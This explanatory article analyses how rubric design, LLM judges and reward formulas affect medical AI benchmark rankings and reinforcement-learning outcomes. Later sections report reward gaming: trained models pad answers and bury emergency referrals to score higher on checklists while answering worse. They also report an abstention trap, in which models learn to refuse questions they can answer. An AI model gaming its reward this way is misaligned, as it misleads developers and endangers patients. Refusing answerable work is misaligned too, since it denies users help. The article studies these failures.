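Gringras also had a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, score the responses with a simpler rubric. This rubric has a gating question, whose answer limits the rest of the score. If the response offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward given their stated constraints", its omission harm can't exceed 1.

In the sedative case, Opus refused to give the patient a schedule but mentioned the emergency department, which the patient had not ruled out. The reply therefore passes the gating question, and the simpler rubric caps its omission harm at 1, compared with a 2 in the structured evaluation. Gemini 3 Flash scored omission harm as zero for all five replies to the patient and all five to the psychiatrist, although only the psychiatrist received a schedule.

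The same thing happened across the benchmark. The structured evaluation found some omission harm in 551 of 767 responses, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 477 of those (86.6%) a score of zero. Kappa between the two sets of scores was only 0.014.

Two physicians graded 100 responses with the simpler rubric, and their scores were similar to those of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Their weighted kappas with the judge were 0.571 and 0.745, compared with 0.578 between the two physicians. By the usual test of an LLM judge, the model was about as good as a physician, so a developer would have little reason to suspect a bad judge. The test could not reveal a problem with the rubric because the physicians and the judge all used the same one.

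The gating question doesn't explain the whole difference, because it only caps a score at 1 and the judge usually gave a 0. The choice of judge also contributed. When Opus judged with the simpler rubric, it gave omission scores that averaged half a point higher than Gemini 3 Flash's.

The structured evaluation may also be too severe. Only seven responses had both physician grades and structured scores. On those seven, mean omission harm was 1.43 under the structured evaluation, compared with 0.14 and 0.00 according to the two physicians. Gringras had planned to have physicians check the structured evaluation directly but did not. He also acknowledges that readers who worry more about patients treating themselves without supervision may want to discount the omission scores.

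The choice of rubric and judge affected which model seemed to withhold more from patients. IatroBench includes 22 pairs of scenarios in which a patient and a physician ask about the same problem. The table shows how much higher omission harm was when the patient asked than when the physician did.

| Model | Structured evaluation by Opus | Simpler rubric with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.65 | +0.06 |
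| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.38 | +0.83 |

Opus withholds more than Llama 4 Maverick under the first method but less under the second. The methods differ in rubric, judge and some of the responses, so the table can't show how much of the reversal comes from the gating question. Still, a developer who saw only one column would either misjudge at least one of the models or couldn't know that the conclusion was in doubt.

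### NOHARM's severity weights

NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, combines the harm from taking actions and the harm from omitting them in one score. Physicians rated both for each action on a nine-point scale, and the score weights severe harm at 24, moderate harm at 8 and mild harm at 1.

The score combines two quantities. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the response recommends, so it falls when the response leaves out something important. Precision falls when the response recommends something inappropriate or harmful. The final score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

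F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Leaving out one of them would cause severe harm, leaving out either of two others moderate harm, and leaving out any of the remaining four mild harm. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. Neither response below recommends anything harmful, so both have 100% precision.

| Response | Recall with equal weights | Recall with severity weights | F1 with severity weights |
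|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends everything except the most important action | 86% | 45% | 63% |
| Recommends only the most important action | 14% | 55% | 71% |

Weighting actions by severity reverses the order, as weighting the critical criterion more heavily did for models A and B. The rule is still compensatory, because three moderate actions count as much as one severe action.

Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and found a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking. They then took the lowest weights in that region that met their target for stability. This protects the ranking from arbitrary choices, such as a weight of 24 rather than 25. But a stable ranking can still reflect the wrong priorities, because stability doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

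NOHARM's "do nothing" reference never recommends anything, so its recall is zero and it can't do well on this score. Its 37% rate of potential severe harm is also higher than any tested model's.

An earlier version of NOHARM, which tested 31 models, shows how much a ranking can depend on what the score counts. Its restraint measure was the share of recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value. Its completeness measure was the share of cases in which the model recommended every highly appropriate action. The model o3 mini had the highest restraint, at 69.3%, and the lowest completeness, at 28.2%. Across models and teams of models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.69.

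A third measure, safety, gave each case a severity-weighted score for avoiding harm. Models with moderate restraint scored highest, because the most restrained models left out too much. When Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-5, a restrained model, to recommend more, its safety score rose.

### How NOHARM's order compares with other benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also compared the earlier version's results with general benchmarks. Safety scores correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. If safety and LMArena scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.64 means that they put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. Completeness had no reliable correlation with any outside benchmark.

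The results conflict most for products built for clinicians, which look up medical references before answering. In the current version of NOHARM, these products score higher than general-purpose models. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models scored higher on 500 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded against the benchmark's consensus criteria.

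| System | Type | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose | 87.7% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 75.2% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 74.3% |

The scoring rules may be part of the reason. Vishwanath and colleagues found that the clinical products did worse on completeness, communication and awareness of context. NOHARM scores only the actions a response recommends, so it gives no credit for communication.

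But the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the scoring rule. NOHARM's cases are questions from one physician to another, which are closer to the intended use of clinical products, while HealthBench includes many conversations with patients. The studies also tested different versions of the general-purpose models. Prompting also affects scores. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models needed instructions to be thorough before they reached their best scores, whereas clinical products did not. A hospital choosing between a general-purpose model and a clinical product should give more weight to the benchmark whose questions resemble its own.

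### When to expect a different order

Close scores are the easiest case to recognise. A half-point gap on a benchmark of a few hundred conversations can disappear with a new judge, set of weights or sample of answers. A ten-point gap rarely disappears when researchers only adjust the weights, but it can if the models fail in different ways, because a new rule then moves one model's score much further than the other's. This happened to GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large when they were ranked by harm instead of average score. Training can create such a difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on one rubric scores higher than its untrained version on that rubric but lower on physicians' criteria.

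Rare critical failures barely affect an average score, and a failure rate reported separately is unreliable unless the test is large. Suppose one model misses 2% of emergencies and another misses 4%. If each answers 100 emergency questions, the safer model will miss at least as many as the other about 27% of the time. A developer who wants to rank models by critical failures therefore needs many more cases in which such a failure is possible.

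*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether advice suits a person's circumstances, excludes harm from its overall score so that fluency can't make up for unsafe advice. Among the more capable models it tests, practical advice scores differ by more than a point, but average harm scores differ by at most half a point. Including harm in the overall score would have hidden how little these models differ in safety.

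A developer who has saved the judge's verdict on each criterion can check how much the scoring rule matters by recalculating the ranking with equal weights, with the published weights and with a veto on the critical criteria. This requires no new grading. If the top model changes with the rule, clinicians have to decide which failures matter most, preferably before they know which model their decision would favour.

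## What models learn when a rubric is their training reward

When developers compare finished models, a flaw in the scoring rule may change only a few places in the ranking. When the rule is the training reward, the same flaw can change how a model answers within a few hundred rounds of training, because the reward makes high-scoring answers more common.

### How a score becomes a reward

Training a model on such scores is called reinforcement learning, and the usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight or sixteen, and a judge scores them. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, give the formula for each answer's advantage:

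advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four replies to the man with chest pain score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is about 22 points, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 71%, 72%, 73% and 74% would produce the same four advantages, because each advantage is the score's difference from the group average divided by the group's standard deviation. If all four replies bury the ambulance advice, training still reinforces the two that score above average.

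If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### How pass/fail scoring causes ties

Strict pass/fail scoring makes such ties common. If a model passes a question with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

chance of a tie = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one answer passes | Tie with 4 answers | Tie with 8 answers | Tie with 16 answers |
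|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 2% or 98% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

This is a problem for critical criteria. If a model fails to send patients to hospital in 2% of emergencies, 85% of its groups of eight responses contain no failure, so a pass/fail reward for that criterion usually provides no signal for improvement.

A model may learn little even from a group with one failure. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If seven of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +0.125 and the failing answer has −0.875. If four pass, each answer has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, so the group has a larger total effect on the model.

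*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ties occur when a model trains on school mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-9B wrote a group of four answers to each problem. In one logged run, 69% of 800 groups were tied, and most of those contained only wrong answers. If the model had solved every problem with the same probability, about 25%, only 32% of groups would have tied. The real rate was higher because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others.

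| Training method | Accuracy with 4 answers per problem | Accuracy with 8 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each answer with its group | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Always count a pass as +1 and a failure as −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so training by comparing answers within groups of four barely improved the score. Pass/fail rewards can therefore work well if the groups are large enough or the algorithm doesn't discard ties. Some training programs also replace tied groups with newly sampled ones.

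Partial credit is another remedy. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a reward for matching the expected answer exactly stayed at zero for several hundred training steps. When the researchers rewarded overlapping words instead, the average reward was 0.23 by the fifth step.

A checklist also gives partial credit, because answers can meet different numbers of criteria, but its yes-or-no verdicts discard information about how confident the judge was. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested this with Mistral-7B as the judge. The researchers rounded each verdict to yes or no in one version, and in the other they kept a continuous score based on how much more likely the judge was to answer "yes" than "no".

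| Dataset | Groups ranked entirely correctly, rounded verdicts | Groups ranked entirely correctly, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| PointRubric | 31.4% | 75.3% |
| RubricHub-6 | 2.3% | 14.9% |

The correct ranking depended on how many criteria each answer truly met, and a tie between answers that met different numbers of criteria counted as an error. Both versions used yes-or-no criteria, so a developer can keep them and still give the training algorithm a graded score.

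### Why guessing pays

The scores a rubric gives to right, wrong and missing answers also affect what a model does when it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If the model is right with probability p, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better even when p is 1%.

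A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining still earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering is the better choice when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure should therefore set the penalty at 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

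| Model's chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

The same reasoning applies to a rubric's points. If a correct dose gains *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, stating a dose raises the model's expected score when its confidence is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). In the HealthBench case about haemophilia, a correct dose was worth 8 points. HealthBench's largest penalty is 10 points, so one penalty for a wrong dose could raise the threshold to at most 10/18, or 56%. A clinician would want to be much more certain than that before telling a bleeding patient how much clotting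 factor to take.

Abstaining shouldn't always earn zero, because in an emergency a reply that offers no advice can be as dangerous as a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining earns zero, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. Deducting 4 points for abstaining lowers that threshold to 50%.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers strictly right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. They recommend stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) applies the idea to training, because a model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one threshold.

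In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else reduced abstentions to nearly zero. Wrong answers and abstentions score the same under that reward, so a group containing only those two doesn't train the model to prefer abstaining. Scoring right answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 gives it that training, and the model continued to abstain on some questions.

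Binary rewards can also encourage caution if abstaining doesn't count as a failure, so caution depends more on which responses score zero than on the number of levels. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a binary reward that favoured expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

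### When a penalty teaches a model to refuse

The threshold formula describes the best policy, but a model may not learn it in training. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mix of questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. The reward was 1 for a right answer, negative for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

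The researchers tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The model had therefore learned from the penalties on hard questions to abstain in general, including on questions it could answer.

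The reward curve rose even as the model became useless, because a model that answers nothing scores zero and its average score at the start was negative. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering, although it recovered after more than 6,000 steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in those groups.

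GRPO's formula can also cancel the effect of the penalty size a developer chose. Suppose seven of eight answers abstain and one is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. With a penalty of 9, its reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation both grow ninefold, so its advantage is still −2.65. A lone right answer would get +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure, whatever the penalty.

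Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The reward has one part for being right and another that is highest when the reported confidence matches the true chance of being right. After training, the developer decides which answers to withhold. With this method, the small model's share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

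All these tests used short factual questions that a program could grade, and training mixtures in which answering every question would lose points. The method could work less well with a rubric, because an LLM judge may give credit to vague or hedged answers.

### What a weighted sum pays for

Most medical replies are neither a single fact nor a refusal. They contain many pieces of advice, and the rule for combining criteria determines which of them are worth learning. As the earlier example of conjunctive groups showed, a weighted sum pays a fixed rate for each criterion, while the pay in an all-or-nothing group depends on the other criteria:

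pay for a criterion = (group's weight / total weight) × chance of meeting all the others in the group

Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth 5 points each. One requires the reply to put the ambulance advice first, which the model does 20% of the time. The other three are easier, and the model meets each one 50% of the time. The table shows the average score out of 20 if the model meets each criterion independently of the others.

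| What the model has learned | Weighted sum | All four as one group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| To meet the easy criteria every time | 16 | 4 |
| The easy criteria, and to put the ambulance first 80% of the time | 19 | 16 |
| The easy criteria, but never to put the ambulance first | 15 | 0 |

Once the model has mastered the easy criteria, learning to put the ambulance advice first in most replies adds 3 points to the weighted sum and 12 to the conjunctive score. Dropping the advice lowers the weighted sum by 1 point, and the model could gain more than that by meeting another easy criterion.

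The conjunctive rule's weakness comes instead at the start of training, when it gives a weak model little to learn from. When the model meets each easy criterion only half the time, the same improvement in ambulance advice adds 1.5 points, half as much as under the weighted sum.

These calculations show what would earn the most, but not what a model will actually learn.

### Training on a plain rating or a checklist

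Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a checklist makes a better reward than a plain grade. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o-mini judging sixteen answers per conversation, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received before rating the answer from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
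| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the gain and the checklist for 4.2. The experiment shows that a graded judgement is a better reward when the judge has specific criteria to consider. It doesn't compare binary rewards with graded ones, because the judge gave one overall grade from 1 to 10 in every row.

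Weights and penalties made little difference. In a separate set of runs, training with the full checklist led to a score of 37.2%, and removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gaps of about a point may be noise, since the full checklist led to a score of 35.9% in the table with a very similar set-up.

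The test was also scored with a rubric, so a model trained on checklists may score higher by learning to include what checklists usually list, whether or not its answers serve patients better. Gunjal and colleagues found a smaller benefit on a test without rubrics. Models trained with science checklists scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions than models trained on plain ratings. They report no similar test for medical advice.

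### Higher scores and worse answers

For *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with checklists of 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept the consensus criteria out of training.

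Each training run had 300 steps, with eight answers per question. One judge, Doubao-mini, supplied the reward, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results. Most figures in the table are averages of three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
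| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, four levels of credit for each | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One rewritten group for the whole checklist | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the model had improved.

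The trained model wrote about 11,700 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 before training. In one emergency, its advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a long text. These replies have the same fault as the long chest-pain reply in the invented example.

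Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs where it made a clear choice, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8. With their own method, the rewritten groups, appropriateness was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. A developer who tested held-out criteria during training could have stopped much sooner.

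### What caused the fall

The researchers attribute the drop in appropriateness to the weighted sum. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge give one overall rating recovered nearly 40%. Coverage rose in both cases. Tripling the weights of critical criteria, which kept the reward a weighted sum, recovered none of it.

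Binary and graded judgements produced similar results. All-or-nothing credit for each rewritten group led to an appropriateness score of 36.8 and four levels of credit led to 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The overall rating, which had ten levels, did equally well. The number of levels therefore mattered much less than whether the reward added up isolated criteria.

Scoring the whole checklist as one all-or-nothing group produced ties in about two-thirds of the sets of answers. The model still reached the same appropriateness as it did with the checklist split into several groups, but its coverage was 1.5 points lower, perhaps because it had fewer informative comparisons to learn from.

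Answer length explains more of the variation in appropriateness scores than the researchers allow. They point out that halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly raised appropriateness, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In some runs, they also penalised the model for moving away from its untrained behaviour. All versions of the 4-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged fewer than 5,000 characters scored above 41 for appropriateness. All the reinforcement-learning versions with longer answers scored below 39, except when the researchers added a criterion for staying on the subject.

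Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Models trained on the rewritten groups averaged 9,800 characters and scored 36.8, while the length-limited models averaged 6,800 and scored 27.1.

Missing criteria are a third possible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier found that judges with a rubric preferred a trained model while judges without one preferred the original, and they attributed this to rubrics that omitted important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly supports this explanation. Adding one criterion, that the reply answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the criteria did. Adding it to the rewritten groups raised their score from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two remedies work together. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the held-out test, so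 adding it is an easy way to improve the result.

When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to add correct, relevant material that no criterion required, the weighted-sum reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, about three times as much as it did for name-dropping. Grouping the criteria still rewards extra material, because a reply can make up for failing one group by earning points in another.

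### How far the result extends

The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with a weighted sum and to 45.8 with the rewritten groups. Neither model used extended reasoning before answering, and both are small by current standards, so larger models may not behave the same way.

The size of the fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers, but only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is related to the judge that supplied the training reward. Across the 34 consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians averaged a macro-F1 of 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65, but no clinicians scored the trained models' answers.

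The best remedy also depends on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna scored the model trained on grouped criteria in their original wording at 22.4 and the model trained on rewritten groups at 20.3. It scored the model trained on the weighted sum at 14.4 and the untrained model at 33.7. The evidence that a weighted sum does worst is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every model trained with a checklist reward lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The closest, trained on the rewritten groups with a strong penalty for changing, scored 53.6 on appropriateness, but its coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. A weaker penalty gave a more useful compromise, with coverage of 30.5 and appropriateness of 48.0. With a weighted sum, the same penalty gave coverage of 27.7 and appropriateness of 27.9.

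Imitation did better than any of these rewards on appropriateness. The researchers trained a model to copy example answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched the rewritten groups on HealthBench. It did worse on other tests, losing 5.7 points on medical exam questions. The rubric was therefore useful for selecting good examples, even though a weighted sum of its criteria was a poor reward.

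The harm was greatest in medicine, one of the four subjects tested. The researchers compared the subjects on four general criteria, including whether the answer was free of repetition and unhelpful material.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness after training on a weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 |
| Science | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 |
| Writing | +16.0 |

The rubrics also differed by subject, with about 7.5 criteria per science question and 27 to 32 per question in the others. In science, the judges disagreed about whether the longer answers were worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90% of clear decisions. A science student may welcome a level of detail that could harm someone having a heart attack.

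### Other ways to turn criteria into a reward

Lan and colleagues train a model on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy, completeness or communication, and then move to the next, rather than adding the classes together. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, models of four sizes scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher when trained this way than when trained on a weighted sum.

They argue that a weighted sum blurs the differences between answers. In their measurements, the variance of scores within a group was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. Smaller differences alone can't weaken GRPO training, because its formula divides by the standard deviation, but they could still matter if random judging errors make up a larger share of them. The order of the classes also affected the result, so a developer would have to search for a good one.

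*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* examines a different problem with adding up scores across criteria. With continuous scores, a judge may separate good answers from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. The first criterion then has more influence, even if both have the same weight. Rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance made rankings worse, partly because it magnified random errors on criteria with narrow margins. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers improved the rankings.

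Other proposals try to withhold unearned credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had received credit and removed the content that each criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

A single grading error can reverse what a model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers score 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%, but the grader gave the first answer 20 points for advice it doesn't contain. That answer is 10 points above the average, so training reinforces it. With the correct score of 40%, it would be 5 points below the new average, and training would discourage it.

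Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether there is support for it. Only the lowest score counts, so the graded judgements are conjunctive, meaning a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Their full method also rewrites vague criteria and adds weight to those the model often fails. It improved scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench's hard questions and by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with fixed answers. The PubMedQA scores don't depend on a rubric, but the experiments changed several things at once.

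Some training rewards also use vetoes. *CARE* (2026) adds up ordinary quality criteria but also generates new criteria against ways of gaming the reward, and a response that breaks any of these new criteria scores zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies its veto to essential criteria and to formatting faults, such as endless repetition.

Vetoes can also hold training back. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mark which criteria depend on others. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. A strict gate removes all the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on fails. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit instead:

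adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) × r)

Here q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the earlier criterion, and r is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. They set r at 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain circumstances. Suppose the score for use of evidence depends strongly on the facts being right. If the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence and the facts have an estimated 20% chance of being right, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32.

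| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, score on 500 HealthBench cases | Llama-3.1-8B, score on 500 HealthBench cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Strict gate | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 62.5 |

The strict gate did slightly worse than the weighted sum for both models. Lv and colleagues argue that strict gates are brittle when the judge makes mistakes. Vetoes in benchmarks have the same weakness. But this comparison uses HealthBench scores, which rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness fell. A model trained with a strict gate could score two points lower on the benchmark and still be more likely to tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance first.
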